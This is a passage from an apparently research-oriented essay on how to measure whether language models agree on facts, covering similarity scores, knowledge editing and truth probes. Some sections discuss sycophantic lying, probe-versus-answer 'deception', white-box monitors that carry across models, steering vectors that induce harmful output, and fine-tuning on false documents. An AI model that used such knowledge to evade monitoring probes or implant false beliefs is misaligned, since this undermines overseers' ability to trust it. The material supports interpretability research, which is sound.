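Models A and B have conflicting accounts, while model C doesn't seem to have a settled one. If we compared only the most common answers, A and C would agree. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compares whole distributions of answers instead, using 20 samples per question and a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical.

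A model with no information about Popov may still give a stable answer by naming the more famous inventor every time. A follow-up question about Popov's claim would help. If model A can describe the claim and still credits Marconi, it has learned about the claim and rejects it. *Same question, different history* (2026) builds this into its design, which covers 21 disputed inventions, 12 languages and 11 models. It records how often a model presents one claimant as settled fact and leaves out the others, and whether naming a rival in the question changes that. A true-or-false label doesn't fit a model that describes both claims. On politically sensitive topics, a developer may also have trained the model to avoid the question.

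Two models can appear to agree because neither knows the answers. Suppose each model answers 10 of 100 local questions correctly, with 5 in common. Both are wrong on 85, so a measure that counts "both right" and "both wrong" as agreement gives 90%. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids counting errors shared between languages as agreement. It takes only the claims that a model gets right in English and checks how many the model also gets right in the other language. Liu and colleagues divide the number of facts right in both languages by the number right in at least one. The same calculation for the two models gives 5 out of 15, or 33%. Both measures require a known correct answer, so comparing the distributions of answers is better for contested claims.

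### A procedure for building the test set

1. Sort candidate facts by frequency, region and whether people dispute them. Three levels of frequency, four regions and a settled/contested split give 24 groups. For frequency, count the documents in each model's training data that mention both the subject and the object. Kandpal and colleagues found that counting only one of them stopped predicting accuracy when the two appeared together fewer than five times. If the training data are secret, Wikipedia page views are a rough substitute. For contested facts, count each account separately, since a document that mentions Popov and the radio may be arguing against him.
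2. Take local facts from local sources. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, provide 60,000 facts in 12 languages, which are useful for the more general groups. But translated questions are a poor substitute for local ones. According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), accuracy on the two kinds in MultiLoKo differs by more than 20 points for some models and languages.
3. Write each statement in several paraphrases, and pair each one with its denial and with the rival claim. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, the false version of a claim differs from the true one only in its object, which keeps the wording from giving away the answer.
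4. Match the groups for sentence length and predictability. Otherwise a lower score for contested statements might only reflect their wording.
5. Report every group separately, with the number of facts in it. If a single overall figure is necessary, state how much weight each group has. Two thirds of the *Fair Fact-Checking* claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, so a plain average over that set mostly reflects those three relations.

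Paraphrases can inflate neighbour scores. As in the earlier example with eleven statements per subject, a statement's nearest neighbours in both models may just be its own other versions. The researcher should either exclude these versions from the statement's list of neighbours or compute the score separately for each wording.

Small groups of statements also need care because they raise the chance level of similarity scores. With 20 statements and *k* = 10, the chance level of the neighbour score is 10/19, or 0.53. CKA has the same chance level if both models have an effective dimension of 10. With 1,000 statements, both chance levels would be 0.01.

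An average of statement-level scores doesn't have this problem, but it may still be imprecise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.13 for 20 facts and ±0.04 for 200. Adding paraphrases doesn't help much, because it doesn't add new facts. For CKA or a neighbour score, one check is to repeatedly split the group's facts into random halves and see how much the two halves' scores differ. Resampling with repeats would create duplicate statements, which would count as each other's neighbours.

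There is no agreed minimum number of test statements per region. Kandpal and colleagues left frequency bands with fewer than 500 questions out of their graphs, but few regions could supply 500 questions from contested facts alone. If a region has only 20 documented disputes, it is better to list the two models' answers to each one than to give the region a score.

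## Checking scores against answers and edited facts

We can use a set of test statements to check whether a similarity score tracks agreement on facts by comparing scores with the models' answers. We can also change a fact in a copy of a model and see whether the score between the copy and the original falls.

### Scores on problems with the same and different answers

Usama and Chang checked similarity scores against models' answers to 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, everyday situations and, in TruthfulQA, common misconceptions. Most of their results are for the 91 pairs formed by 14 of their 16 models. For each pair, they split the problems by whether the two models answered alike, then computed CKA on each group in the middle layers.

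| Problems in the group | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |
| Both models right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

In 83 of the 91 pairs, CKA was lower on problems where the two models gave the same answer than on problems where their answers differed, the opposite of what we would expect if CKA tracked agreement. CKA was also higher on problems that only one model got right, where the models certainly disagreed, than on problems both got right.

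Usama and Chang also sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones, which at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters barely changed the gap in CKA. But the gap varied a lot between benchmarks:

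| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | +0.007 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.122 |

Of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing factual agreement. The models' representations were more alike on the questions that most of them got wrong, so anyone who took a high CKA as a sign of shared knowledge would have overestimated what the models knew on those questions. However, the evidence is thin, because the TruthfulQA gap was no longer statistically significant when Usama and Chang repeated the analysis with 50 problems per benchmark.

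In mathematics, CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they say this explanation needs independent testing. For the other subjects, they propose that hard problems make a model spread its attention more evenly over the prompt, which leaves less room for models to differ. In all six models they checked, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved. They didn't test whether changing the attention would change CKA.

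CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether a model would answer correctly. It averaged 0.274 in the layers after that point. This fits the idea that models process a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

Finally, they compared trained models with untrained ones, whose weights are random. The untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones) and higher neighbour scores (0.592 against 0.435). An untrained model holds no facts in any of the three senses, but its representations still depend on the words in the prompt, so prompts with many words in common may be close together in any two untrained models. Calibration by shuffling wouldn't remove this similarity, because the similarity depends on giving both models the same prompts.

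### Problems with the comparison

These results come from a single preprint, and the groups of problems it compares may differ in more than whether the models' answers match. When two models both fail a multiple-choice question, they have only a few wrong options to pick from, but on a mathematics problem they can give any wrong number. The group with different answers therefore probably contains a larger share of mathematics problems.

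The mix of subjects in a group can affect CKA a great deal. Suppose two models share one direction that separates mathematics from science, and each also has 25 directions that are unrelated to the other's and have a variance of 1. If the shared direction has variance *V*, then, ignoring chance overlap,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{V^2}{V^2+25}.$$

If *V* is 15 when half the problems are mathematics, the CKA is 0.90. When 90% are mathematics, the same two models have a *V* of 5.4 and a CKA of 0.54, even though their answers have not changed.

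The benchmark results may show such an effect. The four gaps average about 0.02, but the gap for all the problems together is 0.067. Part of this larger gap may come from the mix of subjects, though the two figures need not match anyway, because CKA on a pooled set is not an average of the scores on its parts. The gaps for science and TruthfulQA are better evidence because each comes from a single benchmark. Usama and Chang don't give a similar breakdown for same and different answers.

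Group size also affects the scores, since the representations have more columns than there are problems and CKA's chance level is higher in smaller groups. If both models have an effective dimension of 20, the chance level is about 0.10 for the hard problems and 0.09 for the easy ones, a difference too small to explain the gap. But if two models gave the same answer to 600 problems and different answers to 200, the chance levels would be 0.03 and 0.10, so chance would raise the smaller group's score more. Usama and Chang don't report the sizes of these groups or calibrate their scores.

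Some of the recorded disagreements may not be real either. The Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters answered 55.0%, 56.4%, 49.4% and 51.0% of the problems correctly. Larger models in a family usually do better, so the software that extracted the answers may have missed some correct ones.

Several of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile:

- **Models without instruction tuning.** Usama and Chang repeated the difficulty analysis on four of these and report a gap of 0.117. But they give CKA as 0.962 on the problems that no model solved and 0.827 on those that all four solved, a difference of 0.135. Averaging the two hardest groups and the two easiest gives 0.118, which may be what they did.
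- **Neighbours.** The main text says *k* = 5 and the appendix says *k* = 10, with identical scores to three decimals.
- **Late layers.** One analysis gives a CKA of 0.274 after the decision point, and another gives 0.917 for deep layers.
- **Trained models.** Their overall CKA of 0.612 is below the untrained models' 0.864, but their middle layers reach 0.944, which is above it.

The last two discrepancies affect the paper's conclusions. It is unclear how far late layers diverge, or whether training makes models less alike, as Usama and Chang claim, because both answers seem to depend on which layers one compares. Their probe for correctness was also weak, as we saw earlier, so it is an unreliable way to locate a decision point.

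Two conclusions are safer. Models with no knowledge can have a high CKA, which fits Gröger and colleagues' tests with random networks. These data also do not support treating a higher CKA on a group of questions as a sign that the models agree more on those questions, though they do not show that disagreement makes representations more similar either.

### Measuring agreement from answers alone

All these comparisons use the same models and vary the group of problems. Someone choosing between models might instead want to know whether pairs with higher CKA agree on more answers. Testing that requires a measure of agreement that accounts for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions whether or not they learned from similar data.

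Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 640 questions and both wrong on 40. On those 40, they will choose the same wrong option about 13 times, if all wrong options are equally tempting. We should therefore expect about 653 identical answers. If the models actually give 870, the chance-adjusted agreement is

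$$\frac{870-653}{1000-653}\approx 0.63.$$

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) reports that Goel and colleagues (2025) made this kind of adjustment on multiple-choice benchmarks, deriving the chance level from each model's accuracy. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

Identical answers count as agreement even when they are wrong. If 750 of the 870 identical answers are correct, the models share 120 false answers. Two models can each learn that Canberra is Australia's capital from separate sources, because accurate sources give the same answer. If both name Sydney, a common cause is more likely, such as a misconception that appears in both sets of training data. The more that agreement consists of shared errors, the weaker the evidence that models are converging on an accurate picture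 of the world. For a disputed event with no settled answer, we can't tell how much of the agreement is shared error.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe measured agreement on a task with no right answer. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance, and compared each model's top fifth with the passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Models and readers both favour certain positions in a document, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected between sentences of similar position and length. The remaining overlap had a median of 0.093 between pairs of models and averaged 0.040 between pairs of readers.

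This overlap was 0.056 between models released in 2024 and 0.178 between models released in 2026. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but only up to the level at which readers agree with one another. So models can become more alike without getting closer to people's judgements. The study comes from a company, Glasp, and the size of the gap between models and readers depends on how their choices are matched. It also compares judgements of importance rather than answers about facts. But the results support asking each model more than once, as in the earlier radio example, because GPT-4o's overlap with its own second answer was only 0.101, while the overlap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, was 0.203.

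To test whether similarity scores predict agreement, a researcher could compute a calibrated similarity score and chance-adjusted agreement for every pair of models on the same statements, then check whether the two rise together. With 14 models, the analysis would have to account for the 91 pairs not being independent, since each model appears in 13 of them. It would also have to make comparisons among pairs of similar accuracy, because more capable models might have more similar representations and also know more of the same facts.

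### Changing one fact on purpose

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the score responds to a particular fact. To test that, we need two models that differ on one known fact and as little else as possible. Knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights to alter one fact, comes close to producing such a pair.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, explain how the most common methods work. These methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table, in which a matrix *W* turns a key into a value. The key is the internal activation that the subject's name produces, and the value carries information about the subject to later layers. To make a model say that Sydney is Australia's capital, the method finds a value that leads to "Sydney" and changes *W* so that the key for Australia produces it. Keys collected from ordinary text should keep their old values.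 The change to *W* is

$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)K_1^\top\left(K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1},$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the edited key and its new value, and $K_0$ contains the keys to preserve. The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the current one. The remaining terms concentrate the change on the edited key. If this key doesn't overlap with the others, the change can leave them alone, but real keys do overlap, so an edit can also affect other facts. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are well-known methods of this type.

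Researchers often use a weak test of whether an edit succeeded. On the Counterfact benchmark, as *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) defines it, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one in response to a single prompt. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) also requires that unrelated facts stay the same and that the model apply the new fact to questions that depend on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that models edited with the methods of the time did poorly on such dependent questions. After a successful edit, for example, a model might say that Sydney is Australia's capital but still answer that a newly elected member of parliament will work in Canberra.

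An edited model may also keep the old fact internally. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examined edits made with ROME and MEMIT and found that many depend on a single set of weights, typically under 10% of those changed. Removing these weights reversed over 70% of edits that had not been used to choose them. The paper concludes that the edits suppress the original fact without erasing it. If so, the original and edited models give different answers but may still agree in what they encode. A similarity score that hardly changes after an edit may then accurately reflect what the models encode without showing whether their answers agree.

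### How editing affects representations

An edit has no effect on layers before the one it changes, so CKA between the original and edited models is exactly 1 there, and comparing only those layers would miss the edit. *STEAM* (2025) traced the representation of an edited fact through the layers and found that it diverged from the original at the edited layer, as expected. With ordinary editing methods, the new fact also stayed apart from the model's existing knowledge. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to London, the model's representation of that claim did not move close to its representations of other facts about London. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses a different editing method, the original and edited representations grew further apart with depth, especially in the middle-to-late layers.

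Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, measured CKA after edits to 13 models, using between 1 and 10,000 training samples. The average score fell as they added samples:

| Training samples | Rescaled CKA after editing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.958 |
| 10 | 0.852 |
| 100 | 0.801 |
| 1,000 | 0.714 |
| 10,000 | 0.714 |

These scores are rescaled CKA values. Luo and colleagues took logarithms and then stretched each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so 0 means that model's lowest score. If a model's raw scores run from 0.99 to 1, a raw score of 0.995 becomes about 0.50. If they run from 0.2 to 1, the same raw score becomes 0.997. We can therefore see that more editing tends to make a model less like the original, but not how large the change is.

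The scores also include edits that may have failed. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on questions about the edited subject was 25% after ten samples, no better than guessing on four-option questions. So we can't infer from the single-sample score of 0.958 how CKA responds when a model adopts one new fact.

A single edit can sometimes disrupt far more than its target. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small model on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, where each fact states which entity lies a few places along from another. The model's representations came to form rings too. The researchers then used ROME to edit one fact at a time and measured the distortion as

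$$R=\frac{\lVert D_{\text{edited}}-D_{\text{original}}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{original}}\rVert_F},$$

where each *D* is a table of distances between every pair of entities. When the new answer was one place from the old one on the ring, the distortion averaged 1.8 on the paper's scale. At two places it was 21.9, and at four places 27.9. Accuracy on facts that the method was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points in the first case and 67 in the second. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy on other facts by about 22 points on average.

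Larger models may be less fragile, since they have far more room to store facts separately. Nishi and colleagues found similar damage in Llama 3 8B when they changed the order of the months, but they made 36 edits, not one. Unlike CKA, their measure changes when all distances grow by the same factor, so we can't convert one into the other.

These results complicate the idea of using edits to test a metric. A large drop in similarity after an edit might only mean that the edit damaged the model. The size of the drop isn't a good guide to whether the edit worked either. Liu, Chen and colleagues edited GPT2-XL with several methods and took the cosine similarity between its representations before and after, for slightly altered versions of the edited prompts:

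| Method | Edits that succeeded | Similarity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 52.9% | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 96.3% | 0.65 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.6% | 0.68 |

ROME changed the representations most and had the lowest success rate. Some methods also leave traces unrelated to the fact's content. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) found that ROME, and to a lesser extent MEMIT, made edited facts easier to separate from unedited ones in the model's representations, while MEND and MALMEN did not. A metric might therefore detect ROME's edits through these traces, which would not help compare two models that learned different facts in ordinary training.

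Training a model on false documents would be closer to how models normally acquire facts. A developer could generate many articles, timetables and news reports in which Sydney is Australia's capital, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. Nishi and colleagues mention this approach, called synthetic document fine-tuning, as a promising alternative to direct edits. A brief search found no published CKA between a model and a copy fine-tuned this way, and no raw CKA for a single successful edit.

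### An experiment for one fact

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, since it needs only an open-weight model and existing editing software. *FisherEdit* (2026) offers a good starting point. For each edit to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, it records how far the representation of the edited prompt moves, and how far those of ten neighbouring prompts move on average. The experiment could go like this:

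1. Choose about 200 facts that the model states correctly across paraphrases and negations.
2. Make a separate edited copy for each fact, always starting from the original model so that damage doesn't accumulate.
3. For each edited copy, make a control copy. Use the same method to insert a new phrasing of the fact the model already holds, such as "Canberra is Australia's seat of government", and match the size of the weight change.
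4. Keep only the edits that succeed across paraphrases, and record separately whether the model also draws the right consequences and whether a probe can still recover the old fact.
5. Compare each copy with the original at several layers after the edit, chosen in advance. Use the edited statement, its denial, the rival claim, ten neighbouring statements and about 1,000 unrelated ones.
6. Repeat the test with copies fine-tuned on false documents. The controls here would be copies trained on similar documents that state the truth.

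In the earlier example with 1,000 statements and 100 features, a clean edit that moves only one statement to an unrelated position lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.998, and the neighbour score to no less than about 0.997. If a real edit lowers either score to 0.9, most of the drop must come from changes to other statements.

The useful comparison is therefore between each edited copy and its control. If the edited copy scores lower in about half the pairs, the metric can't detect the new fact. If it scores lower in nearly all of them, the metric detects some difference, and the next step is to check whether the edited statement and its rival moved more than their neighbours did. The weights that *One Mask to Rule Them All* identifies allow a further check, because removing them from an edited copy often restores the old answer while leaving most of the edit in place. If the similarity score stays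 the same when the answer changes back, it reflected some other effect of the edit.

This would still only compare a model with its own copies, which start out almost identical. Separately trained models differ in many ways, and those differences could hide a change of 0.002. A stricter test needs a second model that already disagrees with the first. Suppose model A's answer to who invented the radio is Marconi and model B's is Popov. Editing A so that its answer is Popov makes the two models agree, so a score that tracks agreement on this fact should rise. Editing A so that its answer is Tesla leaves them in disagreement, although it may disturb A's representations just as much. If the score between A and B changes by the same amount in both cases, it isn't measuring whether they agree about who invented the radio.

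## Comparing how two models encode the truth of a statement

We can test factual agreement more directly than with a similarity score by training a probe in each model to decode only whether a statement is true, then comparing the probes' predictions for each statement. Earlier we narrowed CKA to the truth labels in much the same way, but that still gave one number for the whole test set.

### How the test works

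1. Collect true and false statements on several topics, in affirmative and negated forms. Label only statements that nobody disputes, and set the disputed ones aside.
2. Train a probe in each model. The simplest kind subtracts the average representation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The result is a direction, and a statement's score is its position along it.
3. Test each probe on topics left out of its training.
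4. Run ordinary text through both models and fit a linear map that turns model B's representations into model A's format. Model A's probe can then read model B.
5. Choose a threshold using the undisputed statements, and compare the models' verdicts on each disputed one.

In step 4, the carried probe gives a statement the score

$$w_A^\top(Mh_B+b),$$

where $h_B$ is model B's representation of the statement, *M* and *b* make up the map, and $w_A$ holds the weights of model A's probe. In the toy example with Paris and the number seven, the map from B to A doubles the first column and copies the second. Model A's truth probe (0, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0) in model B and labels all four statements correctly.

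Researchers usually judge probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but whether a probe classifies "Popov invented the radio" as true also depends on the threshold. Counting statements near the threshold as undecided is safer.

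### From one truth direction to two

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that large enough language models represent truth along the same direction across topics. They trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were over 95% accurate.

Wording alone can't explain all of this transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of statements about cities, without access to a model. The classifier scored 50% on negated Spanish translations, where Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% and 99%. But the probes did much worse when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, and the one on the larger model 55%. The wording classifier got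 every statement wrong on this test, because swapping the word reverses the truth value and leaves the numbers in place.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They approximate the representation of a statement on topic *i* as

$$a\approx\mu_i+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both forms, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two. On negated statements, its gap between true and false is therefore proportional to

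$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2 .$$

The probe fails if the two directions are equally long, and it swaps true and false if $t_P$ is longer. The general direction alone separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and it also worked on topics left out of training. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models, and took this as support for convergence.

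Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two directions changes with depth in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each direction explained about 33%, and the general one dominated in later layers. Comparing an early layer of one model with a middle layer of another could therefore produce opposite classifications of negated statements even if the models had learned the same facts.

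### How far a truth probe generalises

A probe can do well on one dataset by learning that dataset's peculiarities. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions. The probe scored 82% on TruthfulQA but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since about ten examples per dataset were enough for high performance.

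*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they were little better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that the general directions are missing.

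How well a probe generalises also depends on the task and the model. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transferred worse to statements that take several steps to check, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better in larger models, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Training after the initial text-prediction stage matters too. Ying and colleagues' factual probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A difference between a base model and a chat model may therefore reflect this later training rather than a difference in the facts they encode.

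### Carrying a direction to another model

Earlier transfer experiments mostly moved steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's representations to change its behaviour. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mapped vectors for eleven concepts between Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. The concepts included hallucination and harmfulness, but not the truth of a statement. A vector from Qwen2 raised Llama 2's share of harmful outputs from 0% to 96%, as did Llama 2's own vector. By the paper's count, transfer failed in 4 of 216 cases, but its main table shows 10 of 108 results below the unsteered baseline, mostly by small margins. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also moved steering vectors between models of different sizes within the Llama 3 and GPT-2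 families.

Probes are more useful than steering vectors for comparing facts across models because they read what a model encodes, while steering vectors change what it does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred both between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. On TruthfulQA answers and the sentiment of reviews, each model's own best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUROC above chance (0.5), so a transferred probe might reach 0.90 where the model's own probe reaches 0.97. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect.

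This is good evidence that the models encode the distinction between true and false TruthfulQA answers in compatible ways. But the test used only TruthfulQA, so it may be weak evidence about other facts. The probe that Liu and colleagues trained on that dataset barely worked on others.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided learning a map. They described each input by its angles to a fixed set of 300 other inputs, much like a row of the similarity table behind CKA. Each column then means the same thing in every model, so a probe can move between models unchanged. They trained probes to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question just before the model answered:

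| Questions (two options) | AUROC of the model's own probe | AUROC of a carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that dataset. Its own probe worked well, but probes transferred to it from other models performed near chance, possibly because transferred probes partly detect which option a model is about to choose. That option matches the truth only when the model is accurate. Bakker and Louizos found that probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly. A failed transfer doesn't show that the second model lacks the information.

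Results for related concepts are mixed too. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) studied whether models stay faithful to the material they are given. Rotating Vicuna-7B's probe to fit Mistral-7B improved transfer, but not to the level found within a model family. *Rift* (2026) transferred a deception probe between families, but reports that its success could not be fully separated from the structure of the prompts.

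### Maps that import the answer

A learned map can make a probe seem to transfer between models better than it does. Suppose two models each have a width of 4,096, and we fit a linear map from model B's representations to model A's on 1,000 true and false statements. Because the width exceeds the number of statements, the map can usually reproduce model A's representations of those statements exactly, even if the models have nothing in common. A probe trained on model A then gives the same outputs on the mapped representations as on the originals.

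Testing on new statements helps, but a map fitted on true and false statements may still learn to connect whatever separates them in one model to the truth direction in the other. The choice of text used to fit the map can also matter a lot. In Huang and colleagues' results, vectors carried from one model to the other led to harmful outputs 88% to 98% of the time when the maps were fitted on examples of harmfulness, compared with 32% to 94% when they were fitted on another concept.

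Sadeghi and Becker reduced this risk by fitting their maps on Wikipedia sentences. The maps then explained 48% to 70% of the variation on new Wikipedia sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the concepts. So a probe may lose accuracy in transfer because of the map rather than the models. A useful control is to shuffle the sentence pairs, refit the map and transfer the probe again. If the probe still works, its success doesn't depend on a correspondence between the models.

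### One direction, different facts

Two models can classify different statements as true even when a probe transfers perfectly between them. In this invented example, we train a probe on model A and apply it to model B. A positive score means the probe classifies the statement as true.

| Statement | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Seven is larger than two. | +1.7 | +2.0 |
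| Lagos is in Japan. | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Two is larger than seven. | −2.2 | −1.9 |
| Marconi invented the radio. | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| Popov invented the radio. | −1.0 | +1.4 |

In both models, the probe has an AUROC of 1 on the first four statements, which have agreed labels. But the models represent opposite claims about the radio as true.

Sadeghi and Becker made a similar measurement with a probe for "unknown", which predicts whether a model can answer a question correctly. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance. Yet the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer, with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-adjusted measure of agreement) of 0.56 to 0.65. If two models each fail on 80% of questions, their results will match on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.6 means they match on about 87%. Over the 4,000 questions in the study, that would leave about 500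 that only one model could answer.

### Truth or common belief

The training labels determine what a probe can learn. If the researcher labels "Marconi invented the radio" as true, both models' probes may learn to classify it as true, and their agreement partly reflects the researcher's choice. Keeping disputed statements out of the training data avoids this, but then we have to assume that a direction learned from settled facts represents the same thing for disputed ones.

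Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief, because all their training statements are uncontroversial. They did rule out the simpler explanation that the probe measures how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability were correlated at −0.63. But negation doesn't separate truth from common belief, because most people also believe that Paris is in France.

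A model might learn to encode truth from which claims appear together. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appeared with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict the next words. If real models do the same, a false claim that regularly appears among true ones could be encoded as true. A probe could then show which account of a dispute dominated each model's training data, but not which account is right.

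The other kinds of truth that Ying and colleagues tested raise a similar problem. They labelled "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, along with descriptions of behaviour that people generally consider ethical. Probes trained on ordinary facts also work on these sentences, so the shared direction may be closer to "acceptable by the relevant standard" than to "true of the world". One check is to test the probe on common misconceptions that the model reliably rejects. If the probe classifies them as true, it is probably detecting familiarity.

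### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe can indicate that a statement is false even though the model asserts it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such cases in two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On a set of factual claims, the GPT-J probe was 71.0% accurate, compared with 50.4% for the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, the gap was under one percentage point.

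Disagreements between the probe and the model's answers fell into three kinds. In confabulation, the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others. In what earlier work had called deception, the probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. Only the factual claims produced many apparent cases of deception, and the probe also made many mistakes on those claims. Combining the probe with the model's answers beat the probe alone in four of six tests, so each contained some information the other lacked.

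The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from labelled examples while the model answers without any. GPT2-XL trained on correct answers was 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on the factual claims. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the truth of statements it gets wrong.

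When comparing two models, it helps to record each model's probe verdict and answer for every statement. If the probe verdicts match but the answers differ, this suggests that the models encode the fact alike but turn it into answers differently. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should check that both probes are confident and that the answers don't change with the wording.

### Whether a probe result counts as belief

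Marks and Tegmark say their goal is to find out whether a model believes a statement. *Cognitive Dissonance* claims more cautiously that a confident conflict between probe and answer is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another. We can assess this dispute using Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions from earlier: accuracy, coherence, working the same way across subjects, and use by the model.

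There is good evidence that probes are accurate on simple facts. They can also treat a statement and its negation coherently when they are trained at suitable layers on varied statements. They work across many subjects, but not reliably on sycophantic answers or on statements that take several steps to check.

The hardest condition to meet is that the model uses the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark shifted the representations of Spanish vocabulary statements along a truth direction learned from statements about cities. A score of 1 would mean that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence it has in true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this shift scored 0.85, and the reverse shift, from true to false, scored 0.97. Logistic regression, another way of training a probe on the same data, found a direction that classified statements about as well but scored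 only 0.33 and 0.52. A direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor truth probe.

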